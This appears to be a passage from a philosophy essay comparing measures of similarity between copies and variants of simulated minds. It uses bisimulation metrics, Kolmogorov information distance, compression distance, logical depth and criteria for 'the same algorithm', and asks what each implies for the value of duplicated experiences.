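The theorem implies that two separate runs that share no state can never be robustly bisimilar, which is an awkward result for copies of minds. Suppose two computers run M. Each has its own content state and its own distress state, so a model of both has four states. The two runs have no state in common, so no coupling can bring them into the same state, and their probability of meeting is 0. But their distance is also 0, because they run the same program, and continuity would then require a probability of meeting of 1.

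The reason is that someone can disturb one run without disturbing the other. If a fault in the second computer raises its probability of leaving content to 0.1000001, the distance between the runs jumps from 0 to 1. The argument also covers near-variants. For any two machines that share no state, the probability of meeting is 0, so the distance is continuous only where it is already 1.

Suppose that, under some theory of value, a second run adds value in proportion to its distance from the first. A second run of M would then add nothing in an ideal world, as under Unification, but it would add the full amount in a physical world, where no two chips fail at exactly the same rate. The theory would agree with Duplication about almost every real copy, but only because of manufacturing tolerances. Bostrom's reasons for counting two pains don't depend on whether one of the brains is slightly faulty.

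A computationalist could reply that both computers load M from one file, so any change to the file changes both runs and leaves them at distance 0. That helps with exact copies, if hardware faults don't count as changes to the computation, but not with near-variants such as M and NUDGED, which have different files. Fatmi and colleagues plan to study changes that preserve which transitions are possible. Allowing only those changes wouldn't help either, because moving a probability from 0.1 to 0.1000001 doesn't create or remove any transition.

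A better way to avoid the problem is to give each machine a 10% chance of shutting down for good at every tick, and to count "off" as one state that both machines share. A coupling can shut them down together, so two runs of M meet in "off" with probability 1 and become robustly bisimilar. The distance between M and NUDGED becomes 0.072, because the equations are the same as with a discount factor of 0.9. In *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics*, Zurek, Chen and Hanna (2026) also build discounting into their definition as a fixed chance of moving to a final state at each step.

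This escape works only if two switched-off computers count as being in the same state. If each has its own "off" state, giving one computer a tiny chance of waking up in distress makes the distance jump to 1 again.

### What discounting assumes about late differences

The reason discounting removes the jumps is easy to see for machines that differ only in their probabilities. Suppose that, from every pair of corresponding states, the best coupling has at most a probability η of producing a mismatch at the next tick. Then the distance is at most λ(η + d), where d is the largest distance between corresponding states, and so

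d ≤ λη / (1 − λ)

At λ = 0.9 the distance is at most 9η, and at λ = 0.99 it is at most 99η. The guarantee weakens as λ approaches 1 and disappears at λ = 1. *Discounting the future in systems theory* (de Alfaro, Henzinger and Majumdar, 2003) proves more generally that small changes to a discounted system cause only small changes in its properties.

Counting only mismatches within a fixed number of ticks also works, because the effects of a small change have limited time to accumulate. For M and NUDGED, the chance of a mismatch is about 0.08 within 10 ticks, 0.57 within 100 and more than 0.999 within 1,000. Banse, Abate and Jungers (2025) study a distance that combines the two methods by taking a discounted sum of differences over finite horizons.

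Applying either method to minds involves a moral assumption. *Discounting the future in systems theory* justifies discounting on the grounds that a possible bug in the far future troubles engineers less than one today. That is reasonable for software that somebody will repair or replace, but for a mind it means that suffering matters less the later it comes. At λ = 0.9, the distance between a life that turns from contentment to agony at tick 100 and one that stays contented is only about 0.00003. People who care especially about how a life ends would want to give later ticks more weight. Zurek and colleagues point out that researchers often choose a discount factor for mathematical convenience, not because they care less about later rewards, and that it can change an objective to favour the short term.

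A discount per step also depends on how the program is written. If a translation of Shriya's file takes five steps for each original step, a factor of 0.9 per step becomes about 0.59 per original step. The translated mind would discount its future much more heavily, even though its experiences might be the same. Avoiding this would require discounting by experienced time, and therefore knowing how much experience each step contains.

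The mortality reading doesn't require a preference for earlier times. If a mind has a 10% chance of ending at each tick, a difference that would first appear at tick 100 matters less because the mind will probably end before then. But λ then depends on how long minds actually last, so we can't choose it to make the distances behave well. For a mind that might run for millions of ticks, λ would be so close to 1 that M and NUDGED would again be almost the maximum distance apart.

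Zurek and colleagues examine an undiscounted distance, which adds up every difference in score between two runs. It can be finite if the runs can eventually meet. For example, a run of M that starts in content and one that starts in distress can meet at each tick with probability 0.6, so they disagree for 1.67 ticks on average, and starting in distress lowers the total score by 3.33 points. M and NUDGED never meet, and NUDGED keeps losing about 0.027 per tick, so their distance is infinite. Averaging over time makes the distance finite, but a long-run average ignores any finite period, so a thousand years of torture followed by endless contentment would have the same average as contentment from the start.

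No one has found a distance that avoids all these problems. In *Continuity Properties of Distances for Markov Processes*, Jaeger, Mao and colleagues (2014) identified two desirable kinds of continuity and found that none of the natural distances they examined had both. They also proved an impossibility result that partly explains why. Fatmi and colleagues mention an existing distance that never jumps as theirs does, but it can be very small between machines whose long-term behaviour is completely different, such as the coin that always shows heads and the one that eventually sticks on tails.

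For minds with finite lives, the best compromise may be to count every mismatch, weight all ticks equally, and stop at the end of the life. A one-in-a-million chance per tick of permanent distress then makes little difference over a life of a thousand ticks but a very large difference over ten million, which seems right. NUDGED stays close to M no matter how long they both run.

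## Proofs about description length: information distance

Information distance is the length in bits of the shortest program that turns one machine's code into the other's. Because it compares only code, it applies to any two files, whereas bisimilarity distance compares what two machines do step by step and requires someone to label their states first.

### Counting the bits between two files

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string of bits x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, because a short loop prints it. A record of a million fair coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because the program has to contain nearly the whole record. K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given y as input. If y is Shriya's file and x is the same file with one memory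 deleted, K(x|y) is small, because the program only has to specify which memory to remove.

K(x|y) can depend heavily on direction. As Vitányi, Balbach and colleagues (2008), in *Normalized Information Distance*, point out, it is easy to describe how to turn the *Mona Lisa* into a blank canvas, but the reverse instructions have to contain the whole painting. Bennett, Gács and colleagues (2010), in *Information Distance*, present results that they first announced in 1993. They define the distance between two strings as the length of the shortest program that turns each into the other, and prove that it is close to the larger of the two one-way lengths:

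E(x, y) = max{K(x|y), K(y|x)}

A single program can compute each of two strings from the other while being only slightly longer than the longer of the two one-way programs. For two unrelated random strings of the same length, it can contain a third string that marks where they differ, since flipping the marked bits turns either one into the other. Bauwens (2020), in *Precise Expression for the Algorithmic Information Distance*, gives a short proof of the general case. The proof joins two strings with a line whenever programs shorter than n bits can compute each from the other. There are fewer than 2ⁿ such programs, so fewer than 2ⁿ lines meet at any string. The lines are then coloured one at a time so that no two lines of the same colour meet. Each new line has to avoid fewer than 2ⁿ colours at each end, so 2ⁿ⁺¹ colours are enough, and naming one takes n + 1 bits. A program that contains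 the name of a colour and fixed instructions for redrawing the coloured diagram can start at either string and follow the only line of that colour to the other.

This proof establishes the match to within a constant for the simplest definition of program length. The more usual definition requires programs to mark their own ends. Bauwens shows that under this definition, the match for two strings of length n still holds to within a constant if E is at least 1.01 log n, but can be off by roughly log log n if E is smaller. Near-copies are most likely to fall below this threshold, but the error is small. For a mind stored in 10¹⁵ bits, the threshold is about 50 bits and log log n is less than 6.

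The choice of *reference machine*, the computer that runs the programs, matters more. Switching machines changes every distance by at most a constant, which depends on how long a program each machine needs to imitate the other. The constant hardly matters for large, unrelated files, but it can be most of the distance between near-copies. A reference machine could have a very short instruction that swaps Shriya's file for Napoleon's, and on that machine the two minds would count as almost identical. This is consistent with the theory because the constant can be as large as the files.

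A fixed number of bits also means less in a large file than in a small one. Vitányi and colleagues give the example of two related bacteria, *E. coli* and *H. influenzae*, whose genomes have about 4.8 million and 1.8 million base pairs. Because of this difference in length, information distance puts *H. influenzae* closer to a more distant relative whose genome is nearer its own size. Li, Chen and colleagues, in *The Similarity Metric*, therefore divide by the complexity of the more complex object:

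normalised distance = max{K(x|y), K(y|x)} / max{K(x), K(y)}

This runs from about 0 for identical strings to about 1 for strings that share no information.

### Why the distance is universal

Bennett and colleagues prove that information distance is *universal*, meaning that if any computable feature makes two objects similar, this distance counts them as about equally similar. The theorem covers every distance D that is the same in both directions, that a computer can approximate from above, and that doesn't crowd too many objects together. The last condition is

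sum of 2^(−D(x, y)) over all y other than x ≤ 1

which allows at most 2ᵈ other strings within distance d of x. It excludes, for example, a measure that puts every pair of objects at distance 1. The main idea of the proof takes four steps:

1. Suppose that D puts x and y at distance d.
2. Given x, a program can list all the strings within distance d of x. Its length depends on D but not on x or y.
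3. There are at most 2ᵈ strings on the list, so about d bits are enough to specify y's position.
4. K(y|x) is therefore at most about d. The same argument with x and y exchanged shows that K(x|y) is too.

More careful coding gives E(x, y) ≤ D(x, y) + c, where the constant c depends only on D and the reference machine. Li and colleagues prove a similar result for the normalised distance, with an error of at most a constant divided by the complexity of the simpler object. That error is negligible for something as complex as a mind.

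The condition on crowding means that a shared feature counts only as far as it narrows down the possibilities. Two minds aren't close just because both are contented, since a great many different minds are. But two minds are close if they share a single feature that narrows down the possibilities enough, whatever else differs. A theory of value needs the opposite guarantee, that two minds are far apart if they differ in something that matters morally. *The Generalized Universal Law of Generalization* recommends information distance to psychologists because information distance assumes the least about which kinds of similarity matter. A theory that values minds has to assume more, because a difference between contentment and distress has to count for more than a difference in spelling.

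### Exact copies

The shortest program that turns a file into itself copies its input. An exact copy is therefore a small constant number of bits from the original, however large the file. If a run adds value in proportion to its distance from the nearest existing run, an exact copy of Shriya adds almost nothing, as under Unification. A rule of this type, such as the one Stuart Armstrong has proposed for near-copies, also avoids Unification's sudden jump, because a slightly altered Shriya adds only slightly more than an exact copy.

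None of this is evidence against Duplication, because a distance between descriptions can't settle whether two brains with the same description have one pain or two.

### FLIPPED: a small distance and the opposite value

A short program that swaps the words "content" and "distress" turns M into FLIPPED and back. Suppose it takes 20 bits. The swap changes the average score by 4/3, so a Lipschitz bound needs an L of at least 4/3 divided by 20, or about 0.067 per bit. All scores lie between −1 and +1, so with that L the bound excludes nothing once two minds are 30 bits apart, which is about four characters of text.

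The normalised distance does even worse, because the same 20-bit program works on a machine of any size. For a machine like M whose complexity is a billion bits, the normalised distance to its flipped version is at most 0.00000002, so L would have to be more than 60 million. Larger machines need a larger L, so no single value of L works for all machines.

Bennett and colleagues use a similar case to argue for their information distance. A photograph and its negative differ at every point, but people see that they are alike, and the instruction "invert every pixel" turns one into the other. Treating them as close helps with recognising pictures, but not with valuing minds whose feelings might have been inverted.

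The distance also ignores the size of a numerical change. Changing M's probability of leaving content from 0.1 to 0.9 alters one digit, which takes about 3 bits to describe, and lowers the average score to −0.286. Changing it from 0.1 to 0.1000003741 takes at least four times as many bits, because it adds digits, but lowers the average by only about a millionth.

### Renaming: a large distance and the same value

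A machine's code can also change a lot without affecting anything that matters. Suppose a machine has 1,000 distinguishable states, which its code lists in a numbered table. Someone shuffles the numbers at random and updates the table. The machine behaves exactly as before, but a program that turns the old table into the new one has to specify the shuffle. There are 1,000! (1,000 × 999 × … × 1) possible shuffles, so specifying a typical one takes log₂(1,000!), or about 8,530 bits. The shuffle therefore counts as a change more than 400 times as large as the 20-bit reversal of every feeling.

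One fix is to compare the machines under every possible renaming and take the smallest distance. The shuffled machine is then only a constant distance from the original. But the choice of numbering can itself carry information. Suppose one machine takes 8,000 bits to describe and the other is a simple counter with 1,000 states. Some numbering of the counter's states encodes the first machine's description. Under that numbering, a short program can compute either machine from the other, so the smallest distance is tiny even though the machines have nothing in common.

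Taking the minimum for each machine separately, before comparing them, is safer. One can write out each machine's table under every numbering and keep the version that comes first alphabetically. The shuffle then doesn't affect the distance between the two chosen versions, and information can no longer be hidden in the numbering. Merging bisimilar states first would deal with recodings such as SPLIT in the same way.

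Teachers face a practical version of this problem when students copy a program and rename its variables. Vitányi and colleagues describe SID, a plagiarism detector that reduces programs to sequences of basic tokens before comparing them. This makes renamed copies easier to detect, but it doesn't help with FLIPPED, which remains a few bits from M under any numbering.

### STORED: a file that nobody runs

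One fixed program unpacks STORED into M's code and another packs it again, so STORED is only a constant distance from M. Information distance compares descriptions, and running a program doesn't change its description, so the distance is unaffected by the fact that only M is running. If closeness to M guaranteed a similar stand-alone value, an unused backup of Shriya would be worth about as much as her life.

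Comparing traces instead of code would help. A trace records what a machine displays at each tick of a run, so STORED's trace is empty. M moves at random, and its next move gives an average of 0.469 bits of new information when it is in the content state and 1 bit when it is in the distress state. Over a long run, the average is about 0.557 bits per tick. The table shows how far typical traces are from a million-tick run of M.

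| Compared with a million-tick run of M | Distance between traces | Difference in average score |
|---|---|---|
| FLIPPED, same random numbers | a few bits | 4/3 |
| NUDGED, same random numbers | about 81,000 bits | 0.027 |
| M again, new random numbers | about 557,000 bits | almost none |
| STORED | about 557,000 bits | STORED has no score |

Comparing traces separates M from STORED, but the other results are worse than before. NUDGED is now thousands of times further from M than FLIPPED is, because you can't tell from M's trace when NUDGED will leave content early. A second run of M with new random numbers is as far from the first as a machine that never ran is. Two runs can therefore be at nearly the maximum distance and have almost the same value, although someone who values variety might welcome the large distance between them.

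Traces have a different problem if the machine is deterministic. Anyone who has the code and knows how long the run lasted can then reproduce the whole trace. At one tick per second, specifying a run of a thousand years takes only about 35 bits. Almost all of the trace's information is in the code, so the distance hardly depends on how much experience the run contained.

### Limiting the time

Information distance also ignores how long the conversion takes, which Bennett and colleagues stress is essential to their theorem. Suppose someone scrambles Shriya's file with a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, and that gives every file a different result. With unlimited time, a short program can recover the original by scrambling every possible file until one result matches the scrambled file. The scrambled file is therefore close to Shriya's, even if nobody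 could ever restore her from it.

*Time-bounded complexity* avoids this by counting only programs that finish within t steps. A program might then need to contain most of Shriya's file to recover it in time. A computer can also find the exact answer, at least in principle, by running every short enough program for t steps. A long trace may be far from the code that produced it if no program can reproduce the trace within the limit.

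However, STORED remains close to M if its file unpacks quickly, and FLIPPED remains close because swapping two words is fast. The rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route may hold only if the direct route gets a larger time limit, because converting x to y and then y to z takes the sum of the two times. *Depth, Highness and DNR degrees* (2015) gives a related theorem about how the information in a pair of strings divides between them, which also needs two different time limits. Somebody also has to choose t, which has no obvious moral meaning.

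### Logical depth

*Logical depth*, introduced by the physicist Charles Bennett, measures the work needed to produce an object. Bennett first defined it as the running time of the shortest program that outputs the object. *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) explains that this measure is unstable because the shortest program might take a billion years, while a program only a few bits longer prints the same output at once. A slight change in program lengths could then make the depth fall sharply. Bennett's more stable definition, which *Algorithmic statistics* (2016) quotes, is the least time in which a nearly incompressible program, meaning one that can be compressed by at most s bits, can produce the object.

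An object is deep if producing it from its shortest description takes a long time. A million zeros and a million coin tosses are both shallow, because a short loop prints the zeros and a program can just list the tosses. Szabo (1994), in *Measuring Complexity*, compares a hot gas with the DNA of a California condor. Both take many bits to describe, but the gas is shallow because no lengthy process selected its arrangement. Szabo thinks that depth "comes closer to measuring value" than a count of bits does.

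Depth obeys a *slow growth law*. According to *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011), a deterministic program is very unlikely to turn a shallow string into a deep one quickly. So a deep record is evidence that a long computation took place somewhere. This seems relevant to STORED. Bennett wanted a measure that distinguishes a system in which complex behaviour has occurred from one merely capable of it.

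But we can't determine from a deep record where the computation happened, or how often. Anyone can copy the record quickly, and the copy is just as deep. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* also defines the depth of one string relative to another as the time needed to compute the first from the second. Relative to the record of Shriya's first run, a duplicate of that record and the record of a second full run are both shallow, because both are identical to it. We therefore can't use relative depth to distinguish running her life again from copying the record.

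Depth also measures the work an object requires, which may be less than the work somebody did to produce it. If the djinn's shortcut formula in Aguirre's story is short and fast, the victim's states are shallow even if the djinn calculates every moment of agony on the way. M's trace is shallow because each tick takes one quick step once the random numbers are given. FLIPPED's trace is as deep as M's, apart from the time needed to swap the words, so depth doesn't distinguish happiness from misery.

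Changing the reference machine is a bigger problem for depth than for K. *Approximations of Algorithmic and Structural Complexity Validate Cognitive-behavioural Experimental Results* (2015) notes that such a change can multiply depth by a factor but changes K by at most an additive constant.

### What real compressors measure

No program can calculate K for every string. If one could, a short program could use it to search for the first string with a complexity of at least a million bits and print it. But that short program would be far less than a million bits long, so the string's complexity would also be less than a million bits, which is a contradiction.

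A computer can still approach information distance from above by finding shorter and shorter programs, although it can't determine when it has found the shortest. The normalised distance lacks this guarantee because its numerator and denominator can both fall during the search, so the estimate can rise or fall. *The normalized algorithmic information distance can not be approximated* (Bauwens and Blinnikov, 2020) proves that no method whose estimates move in only one direction can always come within a fixed error smaller than 1/2. On a suitable reference machine, guessing 1/2 every time keeps the error within 1/2.

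In practice, researchers replace K with the size of a file after ordinary compression. If C(x) is the compressed size of x, and xy is the two files joined end to end, the *normalised compression distance* is

NCD(x, y) = (C(xy) − min{C(x), C(y)}) / max{C(x), C(y)}

If the files share patterns, the compressor can reuse what it found in the first to shorten the second. *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (Hurwitz, Raff and Nicholas, 2026) illustrates this with short strings. "Ababa" compresses to 4 bytes, and adding "babab" brings the total to 5, so the distance is (5 − 4)/4 = 0.25. Adding "abcefg", which takes 5 bytes alone, to "ababa" instead brings the total to 8, so the distance is (8 − 4)/5 = 0.8.

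The method has worked well on real data. Li and colleagues applied it to the mitochondrial genomes of 20 mammals, each about 18,000 bases long. Biologists had disagreed about which two of three groups were most closely related: primates, rodents, and the group that includes cats, horses and whales. An earlier method gave one answer for half the proteins and another for the other half. The compression method grouped primates with cats, horses and whales, which was the accepted view. Vitányi and colleagues report that every branch of the resulting tree matched the current classification.

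It can fail on exact copies, though. Vitányi (2012), in *Information Distance*, reports that the distance from a mitochondrial genome to itself is between 0.002 and 0.006 with a compressor called PPMZ, but between 0.5 and 1 with the common program gzip. Large files are also a problem, because gzip looks for repetitions only within the last 32 kilobytes. If Shriya's file is longer than that, gzip can no longer refer to the start of the first copy when it reaches the second, and will treat the two copies as largely unrelated.

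Better compression doesn't always make classification more accurate. Hurwitz, Nicholas and Raff (2024), in *Neural Normalized Compression Distance and the Disconnect Between Compression and Classification*, tested a compressor built on a small language model. It reduced two collections of text to about 25% of their original size, while gzip reduced them only to 79% and 82%. When they used the distances to sort texts by topic, the language model was more accurate than gzip on one collection and less accurate on the other. The 2026 survey suggests that two texts joined together are unlike the model's training data, which makes the model worse at detecting what they share.

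Ordinary compressors also miss patterns that take a lot of calculation to find. Li and colleagues note that a program of about 10,000 bits could produce the first 10²³ bits of π, but no standard compressor could shorten those bits significantly. Compressors also find almost no patterns in data that is already compressed, so the compression distance between a large program and its compressed file is close to 1, even though their information distance is small. The compressor would give the same number if the compressed file were being unpacked and run while the plain code sat unused on a disk, so its seemingly right answer for STORED, where only M is running, doesn't depend on what is running.

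## Shared intermediate states and sameness of algorithm

Information distance compares files and ignores the steps a program takes when it runs. Another way to compare two minds is to list the states each passes through and count how many the lists share. Sorting is a simple test case because many methods reach the same answer through different intermediate states.

*Insertion sort* takes each number in turn and moves it left, one place at a time, until no larger number stands before it. *Bubble sort* sweeps repeatedly from left to right and swaps any neighbours that are in the wrong order. Starting from 4321, the list changes as follows:

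- Insertion sort: 4321, 3421, 3241, 2341, 2314, 2134, 1234
- Bubble sort: 4321, 3421, 3241, 3214, 2314, 2134, 1234

Only the fourth state differs. One measure of overlap divides the number of distinct states that both methods visit by the number that at least one visits, which gives 6 of 8. Another uses the length of the *longest common subsequence*, the longest series of states that occurs in both runs in the same order, with gaps allowed. That gives 6 of 7. Both numbers change if we record something other than the list after each swap.

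| What counts as a state | Shared set of states | Longest common subsequence |
|---|---|---|
| The list at the start and the end | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| The list after each insertion or sweep | 2 of 6 | 2 of 4 |
| The list after each swap | 6 of 8 | 6 of 7 |
| The pair of numbers being compared | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |

More detail first lowers the overlap and then raises it. In the last row, both methods compare the same six pairs, but insertion sort compares 3 with 2 before 4 with 1, and bubble sort does the reverse. If a state also included each program's internal counters, nothing would match until somebody decided which counter in one program corresponds to which in the other.

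Overlap also depends on the input. If the list is 2134, both methods make the same single swap and the overlap is complete. If it is 54321, the proportion of lists they share falls from 6 of 8 to 6 of 16. Two minds could likewise be very similar on a quiet day and much less similar in a crisis.

### How overlap limits differences in value

The shared set of states is a poor guide to value. M and FLIPPED both visit "content" and "distress", so their sets overlap completely, but their average scores are opposite. The longest common subsequence is a better guide. M shows "distress" a sixth of the time and FLIPPED shows "content" a sixth of the time, so at most a third of a long run can match. For M and NUDGED, about 98% matches when they read the same random numbers.

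The common subsequence even gives a Lipschitz bound. Suppose two runs last n ticks and have a common subsequence of k states, and each state has a fixed score between −1 and +1. The matched states add the same amount to both totals. Each run has n − k other ticks, and each of these can change the difference by at most 2, so

difference in average score ≤ 2(n − k)/n

This measure also tolerates delays. The alternating machine and its late-starting copy can match on all but one tick, even though they are as far apart as possible in bisimilarity distance.

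Like the bounds based on bisimilarity distance, this one assumes that value is a sum of scores for separate ticks. It also requires a state to include everything that affects its score. Overlap also doesn't measure whether each state causes the next. If the djinn in Aguirre's story used the shortcut formula for every moment in order, the overlap with the original simulation would be complete, so a computationalist who follows Chalmers needs a separate test for causation.

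### Why no single relation captures "the same algorithm"

It would help if computer scientists could identify the right level of description for a given program. The logician Richard Shore asked for something close to this, a precise relation that holds when two programs express the same algorithm and not merely when they compute the same function. In *When are two algorithms the same?*, Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich argue that no such relation exists.

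Part of their case is that competent people disagree. Euclid's algorithm finds the largest number that divides two others. The usual version divides the larger number by the smaller, keeps the smaller number and the remainder, and repeats. A variant replaces the remainder with the distance to the nearest multiple. Starting from 34 and 21, the two versions go through these pairs:

- Remainder: (34, 21), (21, 13), (13, 8), (8, 5), (5, 3), (3, 2), (2, 1)
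- Nearest multiple: (34, 21), (21, 8), (8, 3), (3, 1)

Both give the answer 1, but they share no pair after the first. People still call both of them Euclid's algorithm, so sameness in the ordinary sense can't require shared intermediate states. Euclid himself used repeated subtraction. On a very simple machine that divides by subtracting repeatedly, the division and subtraction versions can become the same program, so a more detailed description can remove a difference as well as reveal one.

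Whether two programs use the same algorithm also depends on why someone asks. Suppose one program needs the output of another. It can store that output, which is fast but takes a lot of memory, or recalculate each character as needed, which saves memory but takes longer. Blass and colleagues note that this difference is essential on a device with little memory but may be a detail elsewhere.

Their remaining argument is that many small changes can add up to a different algorithm. Blass sorts exam papers by dividing them into small stacks, sorting each stack by insertion, and then merging the stacks in pairs. If every stack holds one paper, this is mergesort, and if one stack holds them all, it is insertion sort. Changing the stack size slightly hardly seems to create a new algorithm, yet enough such changes turn mergesort into insertion sort. Equivalence is transitive, so if no small change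 creates a new algorithm, mergesort and insertion sort must be the same algorithm. Any rule that treats minds as the same when they are close enough faces the same problem.

Gurevich had already proposed an exact criterion, *behavioural equivalence*. It applies to *abstract state machines*, a notation for describing algorithms at any chosen level of detail. Two machines are equivalent if they have the same states, the same initial states and the same rule for getting from one state to the next. Renaming a variable breaks this equivalence, so the criterion is too strict to capture what people mean by "the same algorithm".

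Comparing intermediate states can also miss a great deal, because it ignores whatever happens within a step. Blass and colleagues describe a program that works through a tree of 63 yes-or-no questions by looking up six answers. Another program looks up all 63 and has a separate rule for each of the 2⁶³ possible combinations. Both finish in one step with the same result, so they count as equivalent. Anyone who thinks the extra work matters has to rewrite the programs so that their states record it. Similarly, this criterion can't be used to find out which events in a brain matter, because somebody has to choose those events before applying it.

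### Algorithms without a fixed order of steps

Moschovakis (2000), in *What Is an Algorithm?*, rejects the idea that an algorithm is a machine going through states. Mergesort splits a list in half, sorts each half by the same method, and merges the results:

sort(list) = merge(sort(first half), sort(second half))

Mergesort sorts each half of a list in the same way and then merges the halves, leaving any list with at most one item as it is. Given 4321, a computer could sort the left half first and pass through 4321, 3421, 3412 and 1234. It could also sort the right half first, passing through 4312 instead of 3421, or sort both halves at once. Moschovakis argues that there is no more reason to identify mergesort with one of these machines than with another. Calling the machines equivalent because they all carry out mergesort is circular, since what makes them the same algorithm is what needs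 explaining.

Moschovakis therefore identifies the algorithm with the structure that the recursive equations define and treats the machines as implementations of it. We can prove from the equations alone, without choosing an order of evaluation, that mergesort needs at most about n log₂ n comparisons to sort n items. Two systems of equations give the same algorithm if we can make them match by reordering the equations and replacing the sets of possible values with copies that have the same structure.

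Börger and Schewe agree in *A Behavioural Theory of Recursive Algorithms* that Gurevich's original theory doesn't cover recursive algorithms such as mergesort. However, in *What is an algorithm?* (2016), Gurevich quotes a description of Moschovakis's notion of an algorithm as broad enough to include algorithms that nobody could implement.

Moschovakis's approach is clearly attractive when applied to minds. Suppose Shriya recognises a face and a voice at the same time, and two translations of her file, written for a computer that does one thing at a time, process the face and the voice in opposite orders. Few people would think this makes them different minds. But Moschovakis's criterion is so strict that many ordinary improvements to a program produce a different algorithm. In *Elementary Recursive Algorithms*, Moschovakis writes that there is still no generally accepted definition of an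 algorithm.

### Lining up the states

In *Algorithms and the mathematical foundations of computer science*, Dean (2016) looks for a version of Milner's mutual simulation that could define "the same algorithm" for ordinary deterministic programs, but doesn't find one.

If each step of one program must match exactly one step of the other, two programs count as different algorithms whenever one takes three steps to do what the other does in two. If any number of steps in one can match any number in the other, matching the first and last states may be enough, and then very different programs for the same function count as the same algorithm. A useful rule would have to group the steps into meaningful blocks.

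Dean's example is Kruskal's algorithm, which connects a set of points using the smallest total length of links, adding one link at a time. Two programs may need different numbers of steps to add a link if one stores the network as a table and the other stores it as a list. To match the block of steps that adds a link in one program with the corresponding block in the other, we must already regard both programs as carrying out Kruskal's algorithm, which is what the matching was supposed to establish.

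Deciding which states hold the same data raises a similar problem. A rule written for tables and lists of links won't work for other kinds of data. Dean considers a general rule that pairs two states if the contents of each are definable in terms of the other. This rule is far too broad, because arithmetic can encode any finite list of numbers, so the rule also pairs unrelated states.

Milner's idea requires paired steps to match in both order and data, but no pairing does this for the two mergesort programs. The left-first program sorts 4 and 3 first, while the right-first program sorts 2 and 1 first. Pairing the steps by order therefore matches steps that sort different numbers, and pairing them by data matches the first step of each program with the second step of the other. A graded measure handles this case more easily. The longest common subsequence of the two runs contains three of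 their four states, so this measure treats the change of order as a modest difference.

### Which difficulties carry over to minds

Some of these arguments matter less for a theory of value. A programmer may need one notion of sameness for speed and another for memory, but a computationalist about value has a single purpose. Disagreements about which procedures count as Euclid's algorithm are therefore weak evidence about minds, though knowing the purpose isn't enough to determine which details matter.

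The chain of exam papers is a problem only if sameness of algorithm is a yes-or-no relation. A graded measure can place neighbouring methods close together and the two ends far apart, though not every distance can do this. Doubrovinski's distance between programs for the same function depends only on the most complicated rewriting rule in a chain, so repeating a simple rule does not increase it. For a fixed number of papers, repeatedly adding one to the stack size turns mergesort into insertion sort, yet by this distance the two are about as close as neighbouring methods. Applied to minds, such a distance would not reflect the accumulation of small losses. Doubrovinski also proves that, for most functions of interest, no procedure can estimate this distance even roughly, including procedures with an oracle that reveals which programs eventually stop.

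Dean is content to leave open the question of when two algorithms are the same, because mathematicians mainly want to know whether a method is correct and how fast it is. But someone who thinks value depends on which computations run needs an answer.

The problem of matching up states applies in full when two minds have separate origins, and researchers face a version of it when they compare the insides of neural networks. It is much less serious for Shriya's altered backups. If engineers edit 1% of her file, the parts they left alone keep their names and positions, and anyone who translates the file into another language can supply a dictionary. Overlap is therefore most useful for near-variants with a known common source.

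Even then, someone has to choose the level of description. Chalmers suggests a level fine enough to determine what causes behaviour, which narrows the choice but doesn't settle it. One could calculate the overlap at several plausible levels and trust the result only if the numbers roughly agree. They don't agree for the two sorting methods, where the common subsequence ranges from half of the run to all of it, depending on the level.

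Unlike a comparison of outputs, overlap can distinguish a mind that works through a problem from a table of ready-made answers. But it weights all states equally. If 90% of the activity in two versions of Shriya is identical visual processing and the rest makes one of them happy and the other miserable, they overlap by 90% but have opposite values. The bound on value doesn't help here, because it requires the whole states to match at each tick, and these never do.

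### Computing the common part once

Matching states in two runs are similar but separate events, just as two people can have similar headaches on the same day. Engineers can also make them a single event. Suppose two variants of Shriya's file go through the same first 90 of 100 steps and then diverge. Running them separately takes 200 steps. A computer could instead carry out the first 90 steps once and then branch, which takes 90 + 10 + 10 = 110 steps. If each step of experience is worth 1, the total value depends on how the steps are counted.

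| What to count | Separate runs | Common part computed once |
|---|---|---|
| Each physical step (Duplication) | 200 | 110 |
| Each distinct step (Unification) | 110 | 110 |
| Each variant's whole history | 200 | 200 |

It is more plausible to count the common part once than twice, because both people have the same past and it happened once. The argument for counting it twice is that two people exist after the branch and both remember all 90 steps. But this would make the value of step 50 depend on what the engineers do at step 90. If they created 1,000 variants, a single toothache at step 50 would become as bad as 1,000 toothaches. Bostrom's test also supports counting the common part once, since before the branch no two parts of the computer could act independently.

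Duplication and Unification therefore agree about the branching run but not about the separate runs. If Duplication is true, replacing two separate runs with a branching run removes 90 steps of experience, which is worse if they were pleasant and better if they were painful. Programmers routinely make such changes to save time. Moschovakis considers a program that calculates the same intermediate result twice and a shorter version that calculates it once and uses it twice. By his criterion, these are different algorithms, and the shorter one is an optimisation of the other. So a theory that values the two differently can at least be based on a difference in the computation, even though every output is the same.

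A computationalist could still defend counting the common part twice. Chalmers allows one physical system to carry out many computations at once, so the first 90 steps could belong to a run of each variant. But by the same reasoning, every coarser computation that Shriya's brain carries out would count as another mind, unless something else rules it out.

### Minds that share a part at the same time

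Two variants of a mind can share components throughout their run, not only before they diverge. At every time step, 90 components could serve both variants while each has 10 of its own. The two minds might then share a visual system but have separate moods. The shared part can't count as a single past, because both minds are using it now.

Many people assume that conscious minds can't overlap like this. *Conscious Subjects Needn't Be Determinately Countable* (2024) calls the underlying principle the Transitivity of Unity. It implies that if some subject has experiences A and B together, and some subject has B and C together, then a single subject has A and C together. Overlapping minds would violate this principle, because B could belong to both minds while A belonged only to one and C only to the other.

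Schwitzgebel and Nelson explain how this could happen on Global Workspace theories, which hold that information is conscious if the brain broadcasts it widely to other processes. Suppose those processes form two clusters, with some information reaching both and some reaching only one. Schwitzgebel and Nelson see no reason there must always be a sharp line between one subject with patchy access to information and two subjects who exchange some of it.

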